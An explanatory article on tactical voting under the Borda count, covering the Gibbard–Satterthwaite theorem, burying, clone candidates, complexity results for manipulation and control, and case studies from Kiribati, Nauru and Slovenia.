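- **Manipulable:** on some profile, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same.

A Borda count with a fixed tie-break is neither dictatorial nor imposing, so it is manipulable. The same is true of plurality, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's rule. The theorem proves only that there is some profile in which a voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. It does not show how often such profiles occur or how easily a voter can find the right false ranking.

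One proof uses Arrow's theorem. It starts with a rule that is neither imposing nor manipulable. To compare x and y, it moves both to the top of every ballot, keeps each voter's order between them, and checks which one wins. These comparisons form a group ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives. By Arrow's theorem, some voter dictates that ranking, and the original rule always elects that voter's first choice.

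There are a few ways around the theorem. If the candidates lie on a line, such as left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction, voters can't manipulate a rule that elects the median voter's favourite. Using chance to choose the winner also helps, but Gibbard proved in 1977 that any such rule that is immune to manipulation is a mixture of rules under which a single voter decides and rules under which only two candidates can win.

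In one of these lotteries, each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. The lottery draws two candidates and one voter at random, and elects whichever candidate the voter ranks higher. The chances are proportional because a Borda score counts how often voters rank the candidate above a rival. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot only ever decides between two candidates. For Borda's 21 electors, the chances are 41% for C, 33% for B and 25% for A. Few organisations would accept that high a chance of electing A, the Condorcet loser.

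### Burying and compromising

Suppose 100 people use a Borda count to choose a city for a group trip.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | Orlando | New York | Iqaluit |
| 44 | New York | Orlando | Iqaluit |
| 4 | Iqaluit | New York | Orlando |
| 4 | Iqaluit | Orlando | New York |

If everyone votes sincerely, Orlando wins with 144 points, against 140 for New York and 16 for Iqaluit, a small town in the Canadian Arctic.

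Burying means ranking a strong rival below its place in one's true preferences. A New York supporter can bury Orlando by voting New York, Iqaluit, Orlando, which moves one point from Orlando to Iqaluit. If four supporters do this, New York and Orlando tie at 140 points. If five do, New York wins 140 to 139, and Iqaluit has 21.

Compromising means ranking an acceptable candidate above one's favourite to stop someone worse. Four Iqaluit supporters prefer New York to Orlando. If they all put New York first and Iqaluit second, New York gains four points and ties with Orlando at 144. One New York supporter could then break the tie by burying Orlando.

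Both tactics widen the gap between the two front-runners on a ballot, up to a maximum of m − 1 points. A New York supporter who buries Orlando raises New York's lead on that ballot from one point to two. With ten candidates, a voter whose true first and second choices are the front-runners can raise the lead from one point to nine. Voters who know who the front-runners are can therefore have much more influence than those who don't.

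When a group plans to vote tactically, some members may not follow the plan. Slinko and White called a strategic ballot *safe* if, however many members cast it, it never produces a result that the group likes less than the result of sincere voting. Burying Orlando is safe for the New York supporters as long as everyone else votes sincerely. If fewer than 4 of them do it, the result doesn't change, and if 5 to 44 do, New York wins. Conitzer and Walsh report that fast algorithms can find safe strategic ballots in a Borda count.

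### When both sides bury

The plan is much riskier if Orlando's supporters also bury New York. The table shows the scores when each large group either votes sincerely or buries its rival. The eight Iqaluit supporters always vote sincerely.

| New York supporters | Orlando supporters | Orlando | New York | Iqaluit | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | Sincere | 144 | 140 | 16 | Orlando |
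| Bury | Sincere | 100 | 140 | 60 | New York |
| Sincere | Bury | 144 | 92 | 64 | Orlando |
| Bury | Bury | 100 | 92 | 108 | Iqaluit |

If the supporters of the other two cities all bury their rival, Iqaluit wins, even though 92 of the 100 voters sincerely rank it last. At least 85 of those 92 have to bury their rival for Iqaluit to win.

By the voters' true preferences, Iqaluit is a Condorcet loser because it loses to every other city by 92 to 8. The Borda count is guaranteed never to elect a Condorcet loser, but this guarantee applies to the ballots people submit. On those ballots, Iqaluit beats Orlando by 52 to 48 and New York by 56 to 44, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule would elect it too.

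Either group could prevent Iqaluit from winning by voting sincerely, but the other group's city would then win. Orlando's supporters and New York's supporters would therefore each prefer that the other group stop burying. If each group expects the other to back down, both continue and Iqaluit wins.

Partial burying can also be a defence. If 40 New York supporters bury Orlando, Orlando still wins if between 37 and 47 of its own supporters bury New York. If fewer do, New York wins or ties, and if all 48 do, Orlando and Iqaluit tie at 104. If all 44 New York supporters bury Orlando, Orlando cannot win outright, however many of its supporters bury New York.

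### What happens when voters anticipate each other?

*A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) analyses voters who act on their expectations about which candidates will be in a close race. In a *voting equilibrium*, these expectations lead people to cast ballots whose result justifies the expectations. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) notes that such an equilibrium exists for every positional rule, including the Borda count.

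In *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, Myerson (1999) explains how a rational voter should fill in the ballot. One vote matters only in a close race, so the voter puts the serious contender they prefer in first place and the one they dislike in last place. Candidates with no real chance go in the middle, even if the voter considers one of them the best or the worst.

Suppose all 100 voters in the group trip example follow this advice and expect Iqaluit to finish a clear third. Everyone, including Iqaluit's own supporters, then ranks Iqaluit between Orlando and New York. Orlando gets 104 points, Iqaluit 100 and New York 96. Iqaluit comes second, so the expectation was wrong, and the ballots are not an equilibrium.

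The same argument applies to any Borda count with three candidates and complete ballots, as long as every voter prefers one of the two front-runners to the other. A candidate ranked in the middle of every ballot gets the average score, so they can't be alone in last place. So in equilibrium, no candidate finishes a clear third, however unpopular. Plurality voting tends to have the opposite effect, because supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning switch to someone else, and opponents have no reason to vote for that candidate.

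The 108-point victory for Iqaluit isn't an equilibrium either. Most voters buried a rival because they expected a race between Orlando and New York, and if they had foreseen the result, five New York supporters could have restored their sincere ballots and elected Orlando by 105 to 103. But there are other equilibria, depending on how strongly voters feel:

- All 48 Orlando supporters and 28 of the New York supporters bury their rival. Orlando wins with 116 points, and the other two cities have 92 each.
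- All 44 New York supporters and 40 of the Orlando supporters bury their rival. Every city has 100 points, so Iqaluit has a real chance of winning.

The political scientist Burt Monroe applied Myerson and Weber's theory to such cases in his 2001 paper *Raising Turkeys*. The "turkeys" are unwanted candidates who become contenders because of tactical voting.

It is less clear that real voters would reach an equilibrium. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) objects that Myerson and Weber's proof gives no method for finding one, and that voters would need difficult probability calculations even to check that they were in one. Voters may still reach one by trial and error. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996), Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues had groups vote repeatedly, and by the end of a series most votes fitted a single equilibrium.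 Close three-way races were common under the Borda count. Condorcet losers occasionally won, but they did so under every rule tested.

An unwanted candidate also needs some sincere support to win. If nobody ranks Iqaluit first, it gets at most one point per ballot, or 100 in total. That is the average score across the candidates, so it can't win outright. It won with 108 points because eight voters truly preferred it.

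Basteck, in *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, proved a related result in the Borda count's favour. He assumed that voters discard any ballot that is never better and sometimes worse than another, then repeat this knowing that everyone else has done the same. If all the voters like one of three candidates least, the Borda count then elects whichever of the other two a majority prefers. Roughly, no sensible voter puts the disliked candidate first, so everyone can see that this candidate won't win. Each voter then ranks the one they prefer of the other two first and the other last, which amounts to a majority vote between them. The Borda count is the only positional rule that guarantees this and also always elects a candidate who is everyone's first choice.

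By contrast, if the winner is the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last, even a candidate whom everyone dislikes can stay in contention, according to Myerson in *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games*. Rational opponents of that candidate may rank someone else last because they consider that person a greater threat.

### Naming only one candidate

If a voter who ranks New York first must complete the ballot, putting Orlando last helps Iqaluit, because some city has to take second place. If voters may leave candidates unranked, the voter can rank only New York. Whether this is a good tactic depends on how the count treats incomplete ballots.

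| A New York supporter's ballot | New York's lead over Orlando | New York's lead over Iqaluit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, Orlando, Iqaluit | 1 | 2 |
| New York, Iqaluit, Orlando | 2 | 1 |
| New York only, rounding up | 2 | 2 |
| New York only, averaging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New York only, rounding down | 1 | 1 |

With rounding up, a ballot naming only New York is ideal for someone who cares only about electing New York, because it hurts Orlando as much as burying would and gives Iqaluit nothing. If both large groups name only their favourites, Orlando wins with 100 points, New York has 92 and Iqaluit still has 16. The count then works almost like plurality, and the danger of electing Iqaluit disappears. However, voters who name one city have no say between the other two.

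Under rounding down, naming one city gives it no larger lead over its rival than a sincere complete ballot does, so tactical voters still have a reason to fill in the whole ballot and bury the rival. If both groups do so, Iqaluit wins as before. With m candidates, the lead from naming one is m − 1 points under rounding up, m/2 under averaging and 1 under rounding down. By this arithmetic, rounding up turns tactical voting into the milder habit of naming one candidate, though some accounts credit rounding down with this effect.

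In Slovenia, which has used rounding up, only about 42% of voters rank a second candidate, according to Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman, who studied its elections in 2014. Some of the rest may be voting tactically, and others may have no second choice.

### How one voter can find a winning ballot

A voter can easily see which false ranking might help when there are three candidates, but with twenty there are far too many rankings to try them all. In 1989 the operations researchers John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful manipulation took too much computation. They also showed that the Borda count lacks this protection against a single voter who knows everyone else's ballots.

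Their method tests whether the voter can elect a chosen candidate x:

1. Put x first and calculate x's final score.
2. For the next place on the ballot, look for a remaining candidate who would not overtake x with the points for that place. Put any such candidate there.
3. Repeat step 2 until the ballot is full. If no candidate fits at some point, x can't win.

Suppose there are four candidates and three voters. One voter truly ranks them ABCD, and the other two rank them CBDA. If all three vote sincerely, C wins with 7 points, followed by B with 6, A with 3 and D with 2.

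The first voter wants to elect A, or failing that B. The other two ballots give C 6 points, B 4, D 2 and A none. The method fails for A, which can reach only 3 points. B can reach 7 if the voter ranks it first. Putting C second would give it 2 more points and a winning total of 8, so the voter puts A there, where it finishes with only 2. Putting C third would tie it with B at 7, so the voter puts D third and C last. The resulting ballot, BADC, elects B by 7 points to C's 6.

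This ballot combines compromising (putting B above A) with burying (putting C below D). Either tactic alone would have produced only a tie between B and C.

The method never has to revise an earlier choice. If a successful ballot has another candidate in the place where the method puts y, x still wins after the two are swapped on that ballot. The method has already checked that y doesn't stop x from winning from that place, and the other candidate moves down and loses points. For a Borda count, the voter can put x first and the rest in increasing order of their current scores. Even without that shortcut, the method needs at most 190 checks for each x when there are twenty candidates. To find the best achievable result, the voter tries each candidate as x, starting with their favourite.

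Conitzer and Walsh report that working out a Borda manipulation becomes NP-hard, even for one voter, if organisers break ties by consulting a randomly drawn ballot. The problem stays easy if they instead pick one of the tied candidates at random.

### Why two manipulators face a harder problem

Two voters who want to elect the same candidate have to coordinate, because points that one ballot can safely give a rival may be too many if both ballots give them. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) that finding ballots that elect the voters' candidate is NP-hard. Nadja Betzler, Rolf Niedermeier and Gerhard Woeginger independently proved the same result that year. Researchers had already settled the question for almost every other prominent voting rule.

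The proof by Davies and colleagues starts from a number puzzle that is known to be hard. Given n target numbers that add up to n(n + 1), can one write the numbers from 1 to n in each of two rows, in any order, so that the columns add up to the targets? For the targets 3, 3 and 6, the rows 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 work. The targets 2, 2, 8 and 8 have no solution, because only one column can contain both 1s.

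They turn each such puzzle into an election with n + 3 candidates, in which two manipulators want x to win and ties are broken in their favour.

1. Both manipulators put x first, which gives x 2(n + 2) points from their ballots.
2. One rival already has a lead over x of exactly that many points, so both manipulators must put that rival last.
3. Another candidate is far enough behind to be harmless. Both must put it second, because those points would carry any other rival past x.
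4. Each manipulator still has the points from 1 to n to distribute among the remaining n rivals. The number of points that each rival can receive without overtaking x is one of the puzzle's targets.

The points left to distribute add up to n(n + 1), which is also the sum of the targets, so every rival must receive exactly its limit. The manipulators can succeed only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding their ballots would therefore solve every such puzzle, which would refute the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The same conjecture implies that the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute.

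Later work has looked for the boundary between easy and hard cases of manipulation. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) examines two manipulators facing two other voters, one of whom has a weighted vote. It conjectures that the difficulty depends on how the manipulators' total weight compares with that of the other voters.

Manipulators may also care about the whole group ranking, not only the winner. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that finding the best ballots for this purpose is also NP-hard under the Borda count. Under the Kemeny rule, by contrast, manipulators can do no better than to submit the ranking they want as the result. In one of the paper's examples, two voters rank the candidates ABCD, two BACD and one BCAD, and a sixth voter wants the result to be ABCD. If the sixth voter submits that ranking, B finishes ahead of A by 15 points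 to 14. Submitting ACDB instead produces the desired result, with 14 points for A, 13 for B, 8 for C and 1 for D.

Multiple rounds of counting make things harder still. Under Nanson's and Baldwin's elimination methods, the problem is NP-hard even for a single manipulator.

### One extra voter is enough

Since the exact answer can be hard to find, researchers have looked for approximate methods. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein studied a simple one for the Borda count, in which the manipulators fill in their ballots one after another. Each puts x first, then the other candidates from lowest current score to highest, counting the points from earlier manipulators. This method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum.

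Davies and colleagues give an example where it does need one more. Two sincere voters rank the candidates CABD and BCAD, and the manipulators want to elect D.

| Ballot added | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| D A B C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D A B C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| D C B A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

After two ballots, A is still ahead of D, so the method needs a third. But two manipulators could have voted DBAC and DACB, leaving all four candidates tied on 6 points, and D would have won the tie. The simple method fails because its first ballot leaves A, B and C level, so one of them must gain 2 points from the second ballot.

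Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by planning all the ballots together. They proved that manipulators can treat their points as a common pool. For example, two manipulators ranking four candidates have two 3s, two 2s, two 1s and two 0s. If every candidate receives two numbers from the pool, the manipulators can always arrange the numbers into two valid ballots with the same totals.

They designed two methods that use this freedom. *Largest Fit* gives the largest number left in the pool to the rival with the lowest score. *Average Fit* divides each rival's remaining room by how many numbers it has yet to receive, then gives the rival with the highest result the largest number that fits. They tested both on tens of thousands of artificial elections with 4 to 128 candidates. In one set, every ranking was equally likely. In the other, ballots tended to be similar, with a 50% chance that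 the second voter's ballot matched the first. The table shows how often each method used the smallest possible number of manipulators.

| Method | Random ballots | Similar ballots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | 99.7% |

Average Fit remained reliable as the number of candidates grew. With random ballots and 128 candidates, it still found the minimum number of manipulators in 98% of elections, compared with 66% for the older method. Largest Fit is riskier because in some specially constructed elections, the number of extra manipulators it needs grows without limit.

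### Why NP-hardness protects little

NP-hardness concerns only the most difficult elections, which may be very different from the ones people hold. The proof for two manipulators uses an election in which they must give each rival exactly the right number of points. Real coalitions usually don't need to be so exact, or can recruit one more member and use the simple method.

The hardness also depends on having many candidates. With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, and a coalition only needs to decide how many members cast each one. The 44 New York supporters have about 1.9 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Since they should all put New York first, only 45 combinations matter. With weighted votes, as in a shareholders' meeting, the problem is NP-hard even with three candidates. If two rivals are level, the manipulators may have to split their second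 places so that each rival gets the same total weight, and dividing a set of numbers into two equal sums is NP-hard.

If organisers accept incomplete ballots and round up, manipulation is no longer difficult, because each manipulator can list only x, which gives x the maximum score and every rival zero.

In large elections, the size of a coalition is usually enough to tell whether it can change the result. Conitzer and Walsh describe a result by Xia and Conitzer that covers the Borda count and most other common rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. The manipulators' chance of being able to change the result approaches zero if their number grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, and approaches one if it grows faster. With a million voters, this leaves real doubt only about coalitions on the order of 1,000 members.

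Mossel and Rácz proved in 2012 that no voting rule can make manipulable profiles extremely rare unless it is close to a rule that can't be manipulated. The probability that a random profile is manipulable may shrink as voters and candidates are added, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their numbers.

Lack of information is a more practical obstacle. The algorithms require the scores from everyone else's ballots, but real voters have to rely on polls and guesses. In the city example, the New York supporters need to know that Orlando is only slightly ahead, that at least five of them will bury it, and that Orlando's supporters aren't planning the same thing.

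## What happens when extra candidates stand?

Under a Borda count, a group can improve its leader's chances by nominating more candidates like the leader, even if none of the added candidates could win. Under plurality, the same move tends to hurt the leader, because similar candidates split their supporters' votes. Politicians in Kiribati and Nauru have used extra candidates tactically in national elections.

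### How clones help their leader

A third candidate affects the gap between two others only on ballots that place it between them. If C joins a contest between A and B, each ballot that ranks them B, C, A adds one point to B's lead over A, and each ballot that ranks them A, C, B subtracts one.

Clones are candidates so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Suppose 66 of 100 voters prefer A to B. If only those two stand, A wins by 66 points to 34. B's party then nominates C, a clone whom everyone considers slightly worse than B. The ballots are now 66 for ABC and 34 for BCA, and B wins by 134 points to 132. On each of the 34 ballots that rank B first, C comes between B and A and increases B's lead over A from one point to two. On each of the other 66, C comes last, so B remains one point behind A.

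Each further clone adds another 34 points. If f voters prefer B, u voters prefer A and B has k clones, B's lead over A is

f(k + 1) − u.

Nine clones are therefore enough to turn a 90–10 defeat into a victory. Clones also explain why the majority that Borda thought safe rises with the number of candidates. His worst case is a rival whose clones fill all the other places.

Under plurality, the larger side can lose by adding clones of its own. If A's party nominates a second candidate and its 66 voters split evenly, B wins with 34 votes to 33 for each of the party's candidates. Instant-runoff voting avoids both problems when voters rank clones without ties, because when a clone is eliminated, its votes pass to the next clone.

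The Kemeny ranking has a different weakness, which is that adding clones of the winner can make it lose. Suppose 4 voters rank the candidates ABC, 5 BCA and 4 CAB. The Kemeny ranking puts B first. If B gains two slightly inferior clones, A comes first instead, because A's 8–5 majority over B now counts three times while C's 9–4 majority over A still counts once.

### When cloning fails

The trick works best when voters agree that the clones are worse than their leader, so a party that wants to gain from clones should nominate people who are clearly less appealing. If voters on both sides split evenly over whether B or C is better, A wins with 132 points and the clones get 84 each. A also wins against any number of evenly matched clones, because a majority favourite always scores above average.

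Opponents can also defend themselves by burying the leader. If A's 66 supporters rank B below C, A wins with 132 points to C's 100 and B's 68.

A's party can nominate clones too. If every voter ranks each party's candidates in the same order, the party with the larger product of supporters and candidates wins. With two candidates against one, B's party wins because 34 × 2 = 68 is more than 66. If A's party adds a second candidate, its product is 132, and B's party needs four candidates to get ahead again. *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004), a blog post on Crooked Timber, argues that this contest has no natural end. Organisers would have to restrict who can stand, which would in effect be a first round of voting.

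The philosopher Brian Weatherson replied in a comment that, as he remembered it, Michael Dummett had suggested limiting each party to one nominee. Weatherson thought this was a weak answer. The rule also works only if organisers can identify the parties, and a party could still encourage independents to stand.

### Eleven voters on a line

Extra candidates can change the winner even if they aren't clones. Suppose 11 voters are on a line, such as a left-right political spectrum, with one at each whole number from 0 to 10, and each ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Candidate A is at 5.25 and candidate B is at 6.25. Voters 0 to 5 are closer to A and voters 6 to 10 are closer to B, so A wins by 6 to 5.

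Then C enters at 8.25 and D at 10.25. Each row of the table shows a candidate's votes against each of the others.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| B | 5 | – | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| C | 4 | 3 | – | 10 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 6 |

B now wins by 22 to 21, although A still has six of the 11 first preferences and beats every rival one to one. The result changes because voter 7 ranks C between B and A, and voter 8 ranks D between B and A, each of which shifts the margin by one point in B's favour. Nobody ranks a newcomer below A but above B, because both newcomers are to the right of B. If only C had entered, A and B would have tied at 13.

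Plurality would still elect A, with 6 votes against 2 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. C and D take three of B's five votes under plurality but help B win under the Borda count.

### Are C and D spoilers?

Maskin's claim that his condition rules out spoilers depends on his narrow definition of the word. In everyday speech, as he explains, a candidate spoils an election for A if A would win without that candidate but loses when the candidate runs. By this everyday definition, C and D together spoil the election for A.

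Maskin's formal definition assumes a fixed list of candidates and treats someone who isn't running as a candidate whom every voter ranks last. This makes sense for a Borda count because a candidate at the bottom of every ballot adds the same number of points to everyone else. The definition covers only moves from last place to first, and Maskin specifies first place because people usually speak of spoilers in plurality and runoff elections, where each voter names only one candidate.

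In the example, voters 8 and 9 rank C first, but this doesn't affect the gap between A and B. Voter 7 changes that gap by ranking C second. Clones fall outside his definition in the same way, since they help by taking places just below their leader.

Maskin treats a candidate ranked between two others as evidence of a stronger preference between those two, but here that is misleading. If distance measures how much a voter dislikes a candidate, voters 7 and 8 prefer B to A by one unit, the same as voters 9 and 10. Voters 0 to 5 prefer A by one unit, and voter 6 prefers B by half a unit. The distances from all 11 voters total 30.25 for A and 31.75 for B, so A is the better choice by this measure too.

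### How hard is it to fix an election this way?

Computer scientists use the term *control* for changing a result by adding or deleting candidates or voters. They usually assume that the organiser knows how every voter would rank every possible candidate, but can add or delete only a limited number.

Stopping a particular candidate x from winning is easy. Adding a candidate c changes a rival y's lead over x by N(y, c) − N(x, c), the number of voters who rank y above c minus the number who rank x above c, whoever else stands. The organiser can therefore choose a rival, add the candidates that most increase that rival's lead over x, and check whether the rival overtakes x. If not, the organiser tries the next rival. The same method works for deleting candidates, with the signs reversed.

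Making x win is harder because x has to finish ahead of every rival, and a newcomer who helps x against one rival may hurt x against another. The problem is NP-hard whether the organiser adds or deletes candidates. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture, any method's running time must depend more and more steeply on the number of candidates as the organiser's limit rises. They found that this holds even if each voter ranks only two candidates.

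Like the hardness of manipulation, this gives little protection in small elections. There are only 1,140 ways to add three candidates from a list of 20, compared with about 17 trillion ways to add ten from a list of 100. A party that nominates inferior clones of its leader doesn't need to solve the problem or know anyone's ballot.

### Kiribati's presidential nominations

In Kiribati, a Pacific island country, voters elect the president, or Beretitenti, from three or four members of parliament nominated by parliament. From 1979 to 2002, parliament used a form of the Borda count to choose the nominees. Under the *Election of Beretitenti* (1980), the law on these elections, parliament held a secret ballot if more than four members wanted to stand. Each member ranked four candidates, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the most points became the nominees. Voters then chose the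 president in a single national plurality vote.

By 1991 the country's first president, Ieremia Tabai, had reached his three-term limit. Four groups in parliament each put forward two candidates. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) reprints the votes from an earlier study by Howard Van Trease.

| Candidate | Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
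| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
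| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government and Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, had agreed to exchange preferences. Their candidates won all four nominations and shut out Tito, the popular opposition leader. Two of the nominees, Boanareke and Tinga, had received no first preferences. Neither campaigned for president. They returned to their home islands and together received less than 10% of the national vote, which Teannaki won.

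The two extra candidates, Boanareke and Tinga, were useful because each member had to list four names. The alliance had only two serious candidates, so without the extra two its members would have had to give points to rivals. Its two leaders received 28 first preferences between them, and its four candidates filled 111 of the 164 places on the ballots. The total would have been 112 if 28 members had listed only those four and the other 13 had listed only the other four.

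Tito's supporters could hardly have prevented this. Any 26 of the 41 members could have given four candidates 65 points each by varying the order of their names, while the other 15 could have given no candidate more than 60. If parliament had counted only the first preferences on these ballots, it would have nominated Teannaki, Teiwaki, Tito and Tentoa, the leading candidates of the four groups.

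Tito later became president, and in October 2002 he signed the law that abolished the points. Under Kiribati's *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002*, members vote for one candidate in each of two rounds, and the top two in each round become nominees. In an explanatory note, the attorney general wrote that the aim was a more straightforward procedure and didn't mention 1991. ACE Project's *Comparative Data*, an international reference on elections, lists the two-round rule as in force. Fox and Bruyns's 2025 statement that Kiribati uses the Borda count is out of date.

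A similar alliance could still take every nomination under the new rule. With 41 members, a group of 28 could give two candidates 14 votes each in both rounds, and the other 13 members could not outvote either candidate.

### Nauru's fractions

Nauru, another small Pacific country, has elected its parliament since 1971 with the Dowdall system, which gives 1 point to a voter's first choice, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on. Desmond Dowdall, the secretary for justice, invented the system and, according to Reilly, persuaded the cabinet to adopt it as a simpler alternative to transferring votes between candidates. Fraenkel and Grofman found that the government published the new rules on 22 January 1971, one day before a general election that used them.

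Voters must rank every candidate, and the candidates with the highest totals fill the seats in each constituency. Because the points fall quickly at first and then slowly, clones help much less than under an ordinary Borda count. Suppose again that f voters prefer B, u voters prefer A, and everyone ranks B's k clones just below B. A then has u + f/(k + 2) points and B has f + u/2. Adding clones brings f/(k + 2) close to zero but doesn't change u, so B needs more than half as many supporters as A to win, however many clones stand. The table shows how many clones B needs for an outright win in a one-seat constituency.

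| Voters who prefer A | Voters who prefer B | Clones needed, Borda | Clones needed, Dowdall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| 66 | 34 | 1 | 33 |
| 75 | 25 | 3 | No number is enough |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | No number is enough |

Under the Dowdall system, a candidate with more than two-thirds of first preferences wins no matter how many others stand. Fraenkel and Grofman concluded that the system is closer to plurality than to the Borda count. According to *Borda Count*, an online encyclopedia article that summarises their work, about 30% of Nauru's elections would have had different results under ordinary Borda rules.

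Even so, the Nauruan MP Roland Kun described factions running "buffer candidates", who don't expect to win but push the main competitors further down the ballot. Fraenkel and Grofman report his account, but one politician's testimony doesn't measure how often the tactic works. Reilly had found no evidence of damaging tactical voting in Nauru twelve years earlier, but he warned that there was little evidence of its absence. The buffer tactic should be most useful in close contests, where a single clone can be enough, as the table shows.

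Nauru still uses the system. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* cites the Electoral Act of 2016, which still requires voters to rank every candidate. The most recent election was on 11 October 2025, when voters elected 19 members from eight constituencies, according to *2025 Nauruan parliamentary election*. RNZ (2025) reported 60 candidates, but we can't tell from that number how many were buffers. Nauru has no political parties, so a limit of one candidate per party would have no effect there.

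### Slovenia's two minority seats

Voters elect the two minority members of Slovenia's 90-seat National Assembly by Borda count. The Electoral Reform Society's undated guide *Borda Count* lists both Slovenia and Nauru as current users. Jure Toplak told Fraenkel and Grofman that each minority contains two or three interest groups, and that under plurality one group would defeat the others. The Borda count was meant to favour a candidate all the groups could accept.

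The effect of extra candidates depends on whether voters rank more than one candidate, and fewer than half of them do. With rounding up, a ballot that names only one candidate works like a plurality vote.

These short ballots also remove the advantage of clones. An extra candidate makes every first preference worth one more point, so a party's main candidate with fewer supporters stays behind, and falls further behind if some of those supporters name only the clone. Clones can still help on ballots that rank several candidates, but a party that nominates them in Slovenia also risks splitting its own vote.

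In 2008 officials also changed how they score these ballots, giving unranked candidates 1 point instead of 0. If first place is worth as many points as there are candidates, a ballot that ranks only one person in a four-candidate race then gives that person a lead of 3 points instead of 4. Fraenkel and Grofman concluded from both countries that a rule's mathematical properties are a poor guide to how it will work when those properties assume that voters rank every candidate sincerely.

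## Is it easier to manipulate than plurality and other rules?

A large, organised group can overturn a Borda count more often than a plurality vote, and far more often than an instant-runoff election. For a single voter or a small group, the difference between Borda and plurality is smaller, and plurality can be easier to manipulate. In laboratory experiments, people miss many of their chances to manipulate.

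### Why studies disagree

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) gives an example in which 49% of voters rank the candidates ABC, 24% BAC, 24% BCA and 3% CBA. For an electorate of 100, the table shows how voters could change the result under four rules. One of these rules is minimax, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate whose worst one-to-one defeat is the smallest.

| Rule | Sincere winner | Tactic | Voters needed | New winner |
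| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | A | C's supporters vote for B | 2 of 3 | B |
| Borda count | B | A's supporters rank B last | 27 of 49 | A |
| Minimax | B | A's supporters rank B last | 49 of 49 | A |
| Instant-runoff voting | B | None works | – | – |

Most studies test only whether some group could get a result it prefers while everyone else votes sincerely. By that test, the first three rules are equally vulnerable here, although manipulating plurality takes two tactical voters and manipulating minimax takes 49. If the test covered only lone voters, all four elections would count as safe, ties aside. Neither test accounts for how opponents might respond, even though burying by both sides in the group trip example elected the city that most voters ranked last.

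The results also depend on how a study models the electorate. Many older studies assume that each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. In a large electorate, the candidates then nearly tie, so the voters who prefer the runner-up can nearly always overturn the result by acting together. This happens under so many rules that these studies show little difference between them. Other studies treat every possible tally as equally likely, place voters and candidates on a map of opinions, or use surveys and real ballots. These usually produce clearer winners, which are harder to overturn.

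### One voter or a small group

Nitzan (1985), in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation*, compared the Borda count with plurality when rankings are random. Changing one ballot, for any reason, is more likely to change the winner under the Borda count than under plurality, whatever the number of voters and candidates. But if the change must benefit the voter who makes it, the Borda count is reliably more vulnerable only when there are few voters.

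A calculation for three candidates and many voters suggests why. One tactical ballot can shift the gap between the two front-runners by at most one point under either rule. The gap tends to be larger in a Borda count because every ballot separates the two by one or two points, while a third of plurality ballots don't separate them at all. It is typically √3, or about 1.7, times as large as under plurality, so close results are rarer, and an election that a single voter could overturn is about 42% less likely.

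However, when a Borda count is close, more voters can manipulate it. Of those who prefer the runner-up to the winner, two-thirds can still widen the gap between the two on their ballot, compared with one-third under plurality. A voter picked at random is therefore about 15% more likely to be able to change the result under the Borda count. Even with the same electorate and a single manipulator, which rule is easier to manipulate depends on whether one counts the elections that can be manipulated or the voters who can manipulate them.

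Saari (1990), in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, measured how often a small group could reverse the order of two candidates. He assumed that every distribution of preferences was equally likely and that any pair of candidates was equally likely to be the target. With three candidates, the Borda count is the least susceptible of all positional rules. With four, the least susceptible rule gives one point each to a voter's top two candidates and nothing to the others. The Borda count is close to the least susceptible for four and five candidates, while plurality is always among the most susceptible.

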